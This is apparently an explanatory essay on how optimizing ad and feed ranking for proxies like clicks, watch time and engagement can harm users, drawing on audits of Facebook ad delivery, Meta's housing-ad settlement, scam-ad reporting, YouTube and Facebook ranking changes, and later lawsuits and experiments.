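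The long-run metric is revenue after users have adapted. Suppose extra ads raise clicks by 5% at first, but users gradually become 8% less willing to click on any ad. Clicks fall to 1.05 × 0.92, or about 97% of where they started, and Google has lost money by showing more ads. In this invented example, as with the bug at Bing, a short test would favor the worse version. The researchers also built a model that predicts the learned effect from short-term measures, so Google didn't have to run every test for months.

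In *Focus on the Long-term*, a blog post about the paper, the former Amazon engineer Greg Linden (2022) explains why extra ads backfire. Each extra ad comes from deeper in the pool of available ads, so average quality falls, and people gradually look at and click on ads less. Because of the paper's research, Google halved the number of ads on its mobile search pages.

Users got fewer ads and Google expected to earn more, so better measurement helped both. But long-run revenue reflects harm to users only if the harm makes them click less. It misses people who are harmed by an ad but not put off ads, and people who never see an ad that would have helped them. LinkedIn has also run long-term experiments on the ads in its feed, and *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed* (Yan, Tiwana and colleagues, 2019) describes revenue and engagement there as often in conflict.

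### How neutral targeting produces a skewed audience

People rarely know which ads they didn't see, so they can't complain about missing one for a job or an apartment. In a well-known study published in 2019, Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker ran an ad promoting careers in science and technology and aimed it equally at men and women. More men than women saw it, even though women were more likely to click on it. One possible reason is that women cost more to reach, so a low bid loses more of the auctions for their attention.

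Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) tested this idea in *Discrimination through optimization* by running identical ads on Facebook with daily budgets from $1 to $50. The audience was over 55% men at very low budgets and under 45% men at high budgets. Competition between advertisers can therefore skew an audience even if the platform doesn't predict who will like the ad.

Prediction had a much larger effect. With the same targeting and bidding, Facebook delivered some bodybuilding ads to audiences that were over 80% men and some cosmetics ads to audiences that were over 90% women. To test whether Facebook was reacting to users' clicks or to the ads themselves, the researchers made pictures more than 98% transparent, so that people saw a blank white square but software could still read the image. Facebook still delivered the "male" and "female" pictures to different audiences, so at least part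 of the skew came from an automatic prediction based on the picture.

The same thing happened with ads for real jobs when Facebook optimized for clicks. In the most extreme cases, ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, ads for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85% female, and ads for taxi companies reached one that was 75% Black, although the targeting was identical for all three. Ali and colleagues caution that their experiment can't show how job ads in general are delivered.

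An auction can turn small differences between groups into large ones. Suppose an employer bids $1 per click on a job ad, and the platform predicts that 1.6% of men and 1.4% of women will click. Showing the ad is then worth 1.6 cents for a man and 1.4 cents for a woman. If the rival ad is always worth 1.5 cents, every man sees the job ad and no woman does, even though women's predicted click rate is only one-eighth lower. In practice, the rival ad's value varies between auctions, which softens the effect.

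More precise prediction might reduce this kind of skew. A platform that predicts nothing shows a job ad to men and women equally. One that uses only group averages excludes women, while one that predicts each person's interest shows the ad to the women who want the job. The worst skew could therefore come from a moderately capable system. But even a very precise system would reproduce any real difference in how often men and women click, including differences that arose because women have long been unwelcome in an industry.

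### Optimizing for reach instead of applications

Platforms can defend a skewed audience for a job ad by arguing that some people are better qualified for the job. In *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) controlled for qualifications by pairing jobs that require similar ones but employ different proportions of men and women. For example, 98% of Domino's delivery drivers were men, while more than half of Instacart's were women. The researchers ran ads for both jobs at the same time and targeted the same audience, so that competition from other advertisers would affect both equally. They did the same for software engineers at Nvidia and Netflix, and for sales staff at a car dealership and a jeweler.

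The researchers first asked the platforms to show job ads to people likely to respond, which is known as optimizing for conversions. In all nine runs on Facebook, the ad for the company with more female workers reached a significantly more female audience. On LinkedIn, only one of nine runs showed a significant difference, and in that run the ad for the company with fewer female workers reached the more female audience. LinkedIn was also looking for likely applicants, so optimizing job ads doesn't have to skew their audience, although LinkedIn's optimizer may have been weaker.

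The researchers then repeated the Facebook runs with the objective set to reach, which optimizes for showing the ad to as many people as possible rather than to those most likely to respond. Because the platform and the jobs stayed the same, this comes close to a direct test of whether stronger optimization does more harm.

| Objective on Facebook | Runs with significant skew | Gap between the paired ads |
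| --- | --- | --- |
| Conversions | 9 of 9 | Larger for all three kinds of job |
| Reach | 7 of 9 | Smaller for all three kinds of job |

Ad delivery was more skewed when Facebook optimized more for responses. But most of the reach runs were skewed too, so an employer couldn't avoid the problem by picking the more neutral objective. Even with that objective, Facebook's auction considered predicted relevance, and Imana, Korolova and Heidemann hold the platform responsible for the remaining skew. The comparison is small, with three runs per job and objective, and the two sets of ads ran at different times. The objectives also differ in both what the platform optimizes for and how hard it optimizes, so the comparison can't fully separate the effect of stronger optimization from that of the choice of proxy.

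Skewed delivery is misspecification when judged by the public's goal of equal access to jobs and housing. It harmed the people who were not shown the ads, but Facebook's code was working as designed, and an employer who wanted cheap clicks may have been satisfied.

### A legal settlement and a new proxy

In June 2022, the Justice Department announced a lawsuit against Meta over housing ads, along with a settlement. The complaint alleged that Meta used algorithms in deciding which users received housing ads, and that its system discriminated by race, sex and other characteristics. Reuters (2022) reported that Meta denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay $115,054, the highest penalty the law allowed. Meta also had to stop using one of its audience tools for housing ads and build what the Justice Department calls the Variance Reduction System.

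The system starts with everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has recently seen any ad on Meta. It compares each group's share of all the ads shown to these people with its share of showings for the ad in question. If men received 50% of all the ads but 70% of the showings of this one, the variance is 20%, meaning that a fifth of this ad's showings would have to move from men to women for the shares to match. The system then raises or lowers the advertiser's bids to bring the shares closer. It receives a summary of the potential viewer and the latest measure of variance, but not any individual's race or sex.

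The compliance targets require variance below 10% by sex for 91.7% of housing ads with at least 1,000 showings, and by estimated race for 81% of them. According to the Justice Department, court oversight was to last until June 27, 2026.

Imana, Shen and colleagues audited the system from outside by running 36 pairs of identical ads for things other than housing, and switched the system on for one ad in each pair by labeling it a housing ad. In the 18 pairs that tested race, variance was always above 10% without the system and always below 10% with it, and in 15 pairs the system brought it below 5%. Even without the system, variance by sex was below 5% in 15 of the other 18 pairs.

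With Meta's corrective system on, ads reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and reaching each person cost advertisers 12.02% more. In four of six comparisons for a hair product ad that normally went mostly to Black women, both groups saw less of it. Equality improved because the favored group lost access, while the other group gained nothing. Imana, Shen and colleagues also tried dividing an ad's budget between groups in advance. This reached more people in every group at lower cost, so the lower reach and higher cost under Meta's system came from its design.

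Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, but it seems to work less well there. Without the system, the hair product ad's audience was 60–65% Black. Labeling the ad as housing reduced that share to 43–44%, close to the target, but labeling it as a job or credit ad reduced the share only to 55–60%. The settlement's targets apply only to housing, which suggests that the legal duty mattered, though this comparison used only one product.

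The settlement also replaced one proxy with another that has its own gaps. The new proxy counts how often an ad appears instead of how many people see it, so an ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would score as perfectly equal. The targets also give every ad the same weight, however many times it is shown. Using data on political ads, the audit estimates that a platform could exempt the largest 19% of ads, which make up nearly 79% of all showings, and still meet the target for race. The audit found no evidence that Meta had done this, but optimizing for the targets would create an incentive to do so.

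### Scam ads at Meta

In November 2025, Reuters began reporting on internal Meta documents about ads for scams and banned goods. The Pulitzer Prizes page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* collects the articles. In one document, Meta projected that such ads would bring in about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion. In another, it estimated that its users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, meaning ads with clear signs of fraud.

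Meta's ad delivery made the problem worse. According to the documents, people who click on scam ads are likely to see more of them because Meta personalizes ads by interest. This is the same problem as in the pill example, but with real victims, although the reported figures don't show how many fewer people would have lost money with less precise delivery.

Newer tools let the ad system do more. Horwitz tested Meta's controls by placing ads in which he asked people whether they wanted a 10% weekly return on their money. Meta's software generated ten alternatives with AI, including a question about whether readers were tired of "living paycheck to paycheck". It also offered to test them all and move his budget to the most successful. He declined, so we don't know from this test whether the new versions would have fooled more people.

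Meta considers the risk of fraud in its auctions. It bans an advertiser automatically only if its systems estimate at least a 95% chance of fraud, but it charges other suspects more. In the earlier example, a penalty that halved the value of the pill seller's $0.50 bid from 6 cents to 3 would let the shoe ad win. A pill seller bidding $1.50 would still win and would pay Meta extra. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said tests of the penalties found fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue.

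Stone also said that the documents gave a selective view. He said the 10% estimate was rough and included many legitimate ads, but declined to give a corrected figure. He said that user reports of scam ads had fallen 58% in 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content in 2025.

The dispute moved to courts and regulators in 2026. In October, Rhode Island became the first US state to sue Meta over scams (Stanciuc, 2026, *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*). The state alleges that Meta's AI tools sometimes helped scammers make their ads. In another suit, over ads that impersonated financial professionals, a federal judge called Meta's arguments for dismissal "very compelling" (Law360, *Meta Nears Ax Of Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Facebook Ads*).

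On December 3, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had broken EU law by failing to protect users from scam ads. Smalley's *European Commission* (2026) reports that Meta could be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover if the Commission confirms the finding. Meta firmly rejected the finding, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026).

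Americans' reported losses to scams that began on social media rose eightfold, from $0.26 billion in 2020 to $2.1 billion in 2025, according to US government figures in Xcelcor's *What did the EU find about scam ads on Facebook and Instagram?* (2026). Meta's revenue only roughly doubled between 2020 and 2024, so greater reach probably doesn't explain all of the increase. But the figures cover every social platform and include scams that didn't begin with an ad. Cryptocurrency payments and organized scam gangs also spread during those years, so the increase can't be attributed to better ad delivery.

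### Misspecification or an accepted trade-off?

Scam ads begin as misuse, and misspecification adds to the harm. An auction that favors ads with more predicted clicks or purchases will help fraudsters find victims unless another part of the score prevents it. But Meta has known about the problem for years and has weighed the cost of fixing it, so much of the remaining harm looks like a trade-off the company has accepted.

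Meta's decision on verifying advertisers is the strongest evidence for this. Its staff estimated that checking every advertiser's identity would cost about $2 billion and could reduce its revenue by up to 4.8%. In Meta's tests, verification immediately cut scam ads by as much as 29% in places that required it. Meta still decided to verify all advertisers only where the law required it. When Taiwan required it, Meta's systems showed many of the blocked ads more often in other countries, and a document acknowledged that the harm would move with them. Stone said that verification works best alongside other measures, and that advertisers Meta considers verified now bring in 70% of its revenue.

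A February 2025 document also told the team vetting suspicious advertisers not to take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue. Stone said this figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

Meta's experience in China suggests that enforcement affected the amount of fraud more than the precision of ad delivery did. In 2024, Meta calculated that 19% of its advertising revenue from China came from scams and other banned content. A special team cut this to 9% in the second half of the year. Meta then disbanded the team and relaxed some restrictions on Chinese ad agencies, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to 16%. Changes in how well Meta predicted clicks are unlikely to explain such a quick fall and rise. Stone said that the team was always meant to be temporary, and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had told staff to redouble their efforts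 against scams worldwide. But when an employee asked in May 2025 whether Meta would punish the large Chinese agencies behind many of the banned ads, a colleague said no, because "the revenue impact is too high".

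## Did Facebook and YouTube feeds do more harm as their ranking improved?

YouTube and Facebook kept improving their ranking and changing the proxy it optimized, while their audiences grew much larger. Any of these changes could have made their feeds more harmful. Knowing when each change happened helps to separate their effects, although nobody measured harm consistently over the whole period.

### YouTube from views to deep networks

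| Period | Main proxy | How the ranking worked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before 2012 | Views | Counts of which videos people watched together |
| From 2012 | Watch time | Gradually more machine learning |
| By 2016 | Expected watch time | Deep neural networks |
| By 2019 | Watch time and satisfaction | Larger networks, with reinforcement learning in part of the system |
| From 2019 | The same, with a penalty for borderline videos | The same, plus software that detects borderline videos |

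YouTube's early ranking was simple. *The YouTube Video Recommendation System* (Davidson, Liebald and colleagues, 2010) explains that YouTube counted how often people watched two videos in the same session, then recommended videos that often went with those a person had already watched. On the home page, people clicked on these recommendations about twice as often as on a list of the most-viewed videos. The best-known harm was click-bait, but YouTube didn't publish figures on how common it was.

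YouTube's switch to watch time in 2012 changed the proxy much more than the ranker. YouTube then set a goal of a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016, about ten times the level at the time. It reached the goal in October 2016, according to John Doerr's book *Measure What Matters* (2018). With tenfold growth, the total time people spent on harmful videos would have risen fivefold even if their share of viewing had halved.

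By 2016 YouTube's ranker was far more capable. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) describes one neural network that narrows millions of videos to a few hundred and a second that ranks those by predicted watch time. To train the second network, the engineers weighted each clicked video by the time the user spent watching it and gave each ignored video a weight of 1.

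Suppose YouTube shows a cooking lesson 100 times, and five people click on it and watch for 10 minutes each. The network learns a score of about 0.53, which is the 50 minutes watched divided by the 95 showings without a click. This is close to the true average of 0.5 minutes per showing. A video with a misleading title, also shown 100 times, gets ten clicks, but people leave after a minute, so its score is 10/90, or about 0.11. Ranking by clicks would put the misleading video first, while ranking by watch time puts the lesson far ahead.

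The engineers also compared networks of different sizes on past data. They took pairs of videos from the same page, one that the user had watched and one they had ignored, and checked which the network ranked higher. Pairs ranked in the wrong order accounted for 41.6% of the watch time with no hidden layers and 34.6% with three. The bigger networks were more capable, but the test measured only how well they predicted the proxy, watch time. A network that predicts watch time well will promote useful lessons, but it will also promote conspiracy videos to anyone who tends to watch them to the end.

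### Reinforcement learning and borderline videos

Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2019) then used reinforcement learning to pick candidate videos that would lead to more viewing over the following hours, beyond the next video (*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*). Most of their training data came from people's reactions to videos that older systems had chosen, so they gave extra weight to videos that those systems had rarely shown. They also adjusted the method to account for YouTube showing several recommendations at once, which raised viewing time by 0.85% in a live test.

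*The Making of a YouTube Radical* (Kevin Roose, 2019) reports that Minmin Chen, the lead researcher, told a conference the new system was YouTube's most successful launch in two years. If a gain of less than 1% was the best in two years, capability was by then growing in small steps. No published test shows whether the new system recommended more harmful videos than the old one.

One harm from that period seems to have depended on precise prediction. Fisher and Taub (2019), in *On YouTube's Digital Playground, an Open Gate for Pedophiles*, reported that YouTube was recommending families' innocent home videos of children to people who had been watching sexual content. A cruder system would have been less likely to group these videos together or find that audience for them. Because the harm fell on the families, YouTube couldn't have detected it by asking viewers whether they were satisfied.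 The company said it would limit recommendations of videos that put children at risk, but it declined to stop recommending videos of children altogether because that would hurt creators who depend on the traffic.

Years earlier, Yonatan Zunger, then an engineer at Google, had proposed a broader remedy. YouTube would keep hosting videos that came close to breaking its rules but stop recommending them. Management rejected the idea, according to Mark Bergen (2019) in *YouTube Executives Ignored Warnings, Letting Toxic Videos Run Rampant*. In January 2019, YouTube announced a similar policy of recommending fewer borderline videos, such as those promoting fake miracle cures. By then it had also added likes, dislikes and satisfaction surveys to its measures of success.

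That December, YouTube reported that Americans were spending 70% less time on borderline videos that it had recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to. The figure relies on YouTube's own definition of borderline videos and excludes those that people found through searches or subscriptions. Even so, a fall that large is hard to dismiss, and it came while the ranker was more capable than ever. Outside researchers mostly began using bots to audit YouTube's recommendations around 2019, too late to measure how bad the recommendations had been before.

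The remedy may have done YouTube's business little harm. In its later account of its recommendations, YouTube said that demoting salacious and tabloid-style videos had raised watch time by 0.5% over two and a half months. The optimizer had been recommending videos that lowered its own score in the longer run, much as Google had once shown too many ads.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

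Facebook's ranking also started simple. Around 2010, its EdgeRank formula scored each interaction with a post by multiplying three numbers: how close the user was to the person involved, how much that type of interaction counted, and how recent it was. By 2013 Facebook had replaced the formula with a machine-learning model that had about 100,000 weights, as Matt McGee reported in *EdgeRank Is Dead* (2013). The best-documented harm came later, when Facebook changed what its ranking rewarded.

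In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's feed would favor "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, between friends and family. He said the aim was to improve people's well-being, citing research that passively watching videos was worse for them than interacting with others. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result.

Facebook also had a commercial reason, according to internal documents that Hagey and Horwitz describe in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017, and people had been writing fewer posts of their own for years. Managers feared users would eventually leave. The two aims were compatible in principle, and an employee said in a training video that people would probably leave the app if it was bad for them.

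Facebook's internal point system gave 1 point for a like, 5 for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a significant comment or a reshare with text. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

The change did what Facebook wanted commercially. In tests in August 2018, people spent less time on the platform, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but comments fell more slowly and the number of people using Facebook each day mostly improved. Users also found posts from close friends more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But when Facebook's data scientists surveyed people repeatedly that summer, many said their feeds had got worse.

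Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, emailed Facebook that autumn to complain that the most divisive posts were going viral. His example was a BuzzFeed list of things that white people are "guilty of saying", which drew 16,000 comments. Many came from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race, and Facebook's formula counted those arguments as meaningful interactions.

Political parties also adapted. In April 2019, two Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team estimated its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the new algorithm. Parties in Spain told Facebook that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

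None of these sources was neutral. BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of 2018, and a party that runs attack ads has a reason to blame an algorithm. The Polish figure is one team's estimate of its own behavior, and the documents don't name the party. Still, Hagey and Horwitz found that Facebook's own data scientists had reached much the same conclusion, writing that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshares, which the new formula favored.

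### Scoring two posts

The table compares a family photo with a political attack, using Facebook's points and invented numbers of interactions. It leaves out the multipliers.

| Interaction | Points each | Photo: number | Photo: points | Attack: number | Attack: points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Likes | 1 | 120 | 120 | 20 | 20 |
| Emoji reactions | 5 | 10 | 50 | 40 | 200 |
| Significant comments | 30 | 4 | 120 | 20 | 600 |
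| Reshares without text | 5 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 60 |
| Total | | 134 | 290 | 92 | 880 |

More people respond to the photo, but the attack scores three times as many points because people argue about it. A comment calling the attack disgraceful earns as many points as one agreeing with it. The multipliers could put the photo back above the attack if nearly everyone responding to the photo were a close friend and nearly everyone responding to the attack were a stranger. They would help much less if friends were arguing with each other.

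Even if all 40 reactions to the attack are angry and Facebook stops counting them, the attack still scores higher, by 680 points to 290. Facebook stopped counting angry reactions in September 2020, after lowering their value in steps. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, report that people then saw less misinformation and less graphic violence. Facebook's data scientists found no fall in users' activity. Facebook, like YouTube with its tabloid videos, could reduce the harm without losing engagement.

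The switch to MSI changed the proxy, so it isn't direct evidence that better ranking does more harm. The ranker had been improving for years, while these complaints came within about a year of the new formula. But capability may have added to the harm, because a model that predicts comments accurately will also be good at finding the posts people argue about. Facebook hasn't published a test that held the formula fixed and varied only the quality of the predictions.

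One Facebook employee suggested how better ranking could cause harm under any formula. An internal presentation by the employee from May 2018 said that "the better the ranking algorithm, the lower the cost of 'bad' friendships" (quoted by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*). People can accept every friend request without seeing more dull posts if the feed hides them. They end up with many more connections, through which a false or inflammatory post can spread. Other employees disagreed in the comments, and the presentation argued for this effect without testing it.

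### Counting reactions further down the chain

Facebook's ranking also used a "downstream MSI" model, which predicted how much people would comment on or reshare a post as it passed from one user to the next. The model boosted posts for which it predicted a lot of activity.

Suppose the feed is ranking two posts for one user by the points each is predicted to generate. A friend's photo would get 3 points from her interactions, and she won't share it. A political rumor would get only 1 point from her, but there is a 2% chance that she will share it, and a share would generate about 200 points from other people. That adds 4 points on average, so the rumor scores 5 and ranks above the photo. Without the points from other people, the photo would rank first. The feed shows her a post she is less interested in because of what others might do with it.

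In April 2019, a Facebook data scientist proposed limiting the spread of posts that reach people who neither know nor follow the original author. Facebook's integrity team, which works on misinformation and other abuse, later focused on the downstream model. Early tests showed that reducing the model's role for political and health posts reduced false content. Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020.

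Anna Stepanov, who led the work, then asked Zuckerberg to extend the change to other subjects. According to her April 2020 memo, he was open to testing the idea, but Facebook would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". The company had corrected a misspecified objective for political and health posts, but it had also seen evidence of harm on other subjects and accepted that harm as a trade-off for engagement.

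The distinction between subjects also worked badly where Facebook's software couldn't recognize political posts. *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an internal post, explains that the software missed many of them in countries at risk of violence. It therefore sets out a plan to test removing downstream points from all posts in most of those countries, along with two other limits on resharing, one of which would slow posts that were spreading quickly. The month-long test was to cover 4% of users, including 1% as a comparison group. The post favors these methods partly because they don't require anyone to judge individual posts, and it reports that similar measures had caught the most dangerous content in crises in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia.

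In response to the reporting, Facebook spokesman Andy Stone said that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that partisan divisions in the US had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Lars Backstrom, who oversaw the feed's ranking, said that people will find ways to exploit any optimization, and that the integrity team exists to find and limit the damage. In August 2021, Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Backstrom said that for such sensitive subjects, the downsides of engagement-based ranking outweighed its benefits.

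Stone was replying to a stronger claim than the one in the documents. A ranking change can make political posts nastier without being the main cause of a country's divisions. But the documents don't measure how much nastier politics became outside Facebook, and parties might have turned more negative anyway.

### Myanmar in 2017

The most severe harm linked to Facebook happened before the MSI change. In August 2017, Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. More than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh. A UN fact-finding mission considered an estimate of 10,000 deaths conservative.

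About 1% of Myanmar's population used the internet in 2012, when a SIM card could cost hundreds of dollars. Prices then collapsed, and by 2018 about 20 million people there used Facebook. Facebook's moderation didn't keep pace. Steve Stecklow (2018) found in *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* that only two Burmese speakers were reviewing problematic posts for the company in early 2015. Facebook's translation software once mistranslated a Burmese call to kill Muslims as a sentence about rainbows.

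The army also used Facebook deliberately. Paul Mozur (2018) reported in *A Genocide Incited on Facebook, With Posts From Myanmar's Military* that as many as 700 people worked on a covert operation that ran fake pages about celebrities and entertainment and used them to spread hatred. In August 2018, Facebook removed accounts and pages that were linked to the army and other officials and had almost 12 million followers. This part of the harm was misuse, and a chronological feed would also have shown those posts to the pages' followers.

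Investigators blamed Facebook more clearly than they blamed its ranking. The UN mission on Myanmar (2018) called Facebook a useful instrument for people spreading hate and described the company's response as slow and ineffective. It did not estimate how much the ranking had contributed. It called for an independent investigation into the extent to which Facebook posts had led to real violence, and regretted that Facebook would not provide data on hate speech in the country. BSR, a consultancy that Facebook hired to assess its effect on human rights there, also found that people had used the platform to incite violence. Facebook agreed that it hadn't done enough to prevent this.

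Amnesty International went further in *The Social Atrocity* (2022), arguing that Facebook's algorithms had actively amplified hatred of the Rohingya. It cited an internal Facebook finding that over 70% of the views of a video by an anti-Rohingya monk came from automatic "up next" suggestions. That is strong evidence about one video, but it dates from well after the 2017 campaign, and much of the other internal Facebook evidence in the report also dates from later years or concerns Facebook in general. The evidence makes amplification in 2017 plausible, since the feed already favored posts that got reactions, but it can't show how much less violence there would have been without ranking.

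Myanmar is therefore evidence against the idea that the most capable ranker does the worst harm. Facebook used broadly the same ranking technology in Denmark, where nothing similar happened, so the difference must have come mostly from local conditions. In Myanmar, these included an army that was planning atrocities and Facebook's very limited ability to read what its users were posting. If Facebook's ranker added to the danger there, it did so with only modest capability.

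### Young users in court

US courts began to judge the design of social media in 2026. On March 25, a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harm to a 20-year-old woman known in court as Kaley, who said she had become addicted as a child. The jury awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment. The judge refused to order a new trial, and both companies appealed in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

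The case was one of a group of thousands of similar lawsuits, and courts chose a few to try first. The next two plaintiffs settled or dropped their claims. Meta then settled with two teenagers around the start of the second Los Angeles trial (Claims Journal, *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression*, 2026). Snapchat's owner, Snap, was the last remaining defendant and settled during jury selection (Law360, *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*). That left the March verdict as the only one from the Los Angeles trials.

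In a separate case brought by New Mexico, a jury in March ordered Meta to pay $375 million after finding that it had knowingly damaged children's mental health and hidden what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its platforms. On August 6, Judge Bryan Biedscheid added $567 million. He ruled that the company was causing a public nuisance because the "purpose and effect" of its platforms was to optimize engagement even when this harmed teenagers, according to MediaPost's *Judge Fines Meta $567M For Creating 'Nuisance'* (2026). He compared the platforms to factories and the psychological harm to their pollution, which closely matches the idea of an external harm, except that the children were also users.

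Biedscheid ordered a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18, warnings and hidden like counts, but left autoplay, infinite scroll and algorithmic recommendations alone. He reasoned that other platforms have the same features, so restricting only Meta's would put it at a competitive disadvantage (ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026)). The order applies only in New Mexico and sets no deadline, and Meta said it would appeal. In October another New Mexico judge imposed a $25 billion penalty, but that case concerned false statements about privacy and hate speech.

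Meta also agreed in August to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states, which ended a trial in Oakland after about a week. It promised daily time limits for children, pauses, better age checks, stronger controls on harmful content and no push notifications during school hours. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026) lists no change to the feed's basic objective among the main terms. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, had testified that Meta focused on how often and how long people used its products, even if this hurt their well-being.

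### Ranking, other features and medical evidence

Section 230, a US law from 1996, protects platforms from legal responsibility for what their users post. A claim that a feed recommended harmful posts comes close to a claim about the posts themselves, so Kaley's lawyers focused on features other than ranking, such as infinite scroll and autoplay (ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026)).

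Infinite scroll isn't an optimizer, since it works the same way with posts in chronological order and doesn't become more capable as prediction improves. But it increases optimization pressure by giving the ranker many more chances to find something that keeps a child watching. Separating the effects of infinite scroll and ranking would require testing each with and without the other.

Recommendations can also help users. Larry Magid, an online-safety advocate who has advised Meta, switched his Facebook feed to chronological order, found it boring and switched back. In *Instagram is like a digital cigarette and box of chocolates* (Sataua, 2026), he said that teenagers describe much darker feeds than his, with misogyny and racism. The same ranker can serve one user well and another badly, and an average over all users would not show this difference.

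A jury also answers a narrower question than researchers would. The Los Angeles jury had to decide whether the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in harm to one person, Kaley. It did not have to determine how many teenagers the platforms harm, or whether a weaker ranker would have harmed her less. The many settlements are even weaker evidence of cause, since a company may settle to avoid the risk of a trial. Meta maintains that young people's mental health is too complex to blame on any one app.

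The scientific evidence is less settled than the verdicts might suggest. In *Social Media and Adolescent Health* (2023), a committee of the US National Academies concluded that existing research didn't show that social media changes adolescents' health across the whole population, though it recognized potential harms to some young people. Court filings made public in 2025 describe a 2020 Meta study in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta said the study's method was flawed. The study also tested the effect of the whole app, so it couldn't show how much of any harm came from the feed's ranking.

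Evidence also suggests that Facebook could harm young people with hardly any ranking. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) used Facebook's staggered arrival at US colleges between 2004 and 2006 to estimate its effect on students. Their mental health got worse after it arrived, and the effect was about 22% as large as that of losing a job. The researchers think the main reason was that students compared themselves unfavorably with others. Facebook didn't launch the News Feed until September 2006, so ranked posts are unlikely to explain much of the effect. Later ranking could have made these comparisons more frequent or more painful, but the study can't show whether it did.

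## What happens when a feed's ranking algorithm is switched on, off or changed?

Experiments can partly show how the same people would have fared with a weaker ranking algorithm or none, which leaked documents and court cases can't show. Most compare a ranked feed with a chronological one, and a few keep the ranking on but change which posts it favors.

### Turning ranking off on Facebook and Instagram

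The best-known experiment took place around the 2020 US presidential election. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved a random sample of consenting users from ranked feeds to chronological ones for three months (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023). Meta cooperated and supplied the data. The study covered more than 20,000 Facebook users and a similar number on Instagram, according to the Columbia Journalism Review.

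People with chronological feeds spent about 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which summarizes a workshop of academics and ranking specialists from seven large platforms. On both platforms, people with chronological feeds saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw fewer uncivil posts and more posts from moderate friends.

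Guess and colleagues found no significant effect on these users' political knowledge, on how far apart they were on the issues, or on affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own party and toward the other one. In a companion experiment, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, 23,377 Facebook users saw about a third fewer posts from politically like-minded sources. They also saw less uncivil language, but their attitudes did not change detectably on any of eight measures.

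Meta took these results as good news, but Iyer and Schroeder (2023), in *What Can We Learn from the First Studies*, argue that they provide little evidence about the most serious criticism of engagement-based ranking, that it rewards politicians and publishers for being divisive. Ravi Iyer had spent more than four years at Meta working on the effects of its ranking. The friends, publishers and politicians around users with chronological feeds had still adapted to the ranking everyone else used. People's views on issues that matter to them are also fairly stable, so changing one source of information for three months may not shift those views measurably.

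Iyer and Schroeder also think a chronological feed is a poor baseline. It gives the most space to whoever posts the most, and on Facebook it can mix friends' news with every post from every group a person has joined. A chronological feed of only friends' own posts would probably have performed very differently.

### Emergency changes during the experiment

The ranked feed in the 2020 experiment also differed from Facebook's usual one. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to its ranking around the election, partly to limit false claims of voter fraud. The experiment ran from September 24 to December 23, so many of these changes affected the feed used for comparison, but the paper on the experiment did not report them.

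Using a separate dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views on Facebook fell by about 24% after the election. In the original experiment, the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. If the chronological feed's share is set to 100, the ranked feed's share is 59. Undoing a 24% cut would raise that to about 78, so the emergency changes might explain around half of the gap between the two feeds.

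That arithmetic is rough because the two studies defined "untrustworthy" differently and the emergency changes covered only part of the experiment. A surge in election rumors could also have hidden some of the changes' effect. But *Science*, which had published the experiment, responded to the criticism with an editorial warning that Meta's emergency efforts may have swayed the conclusions, according to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

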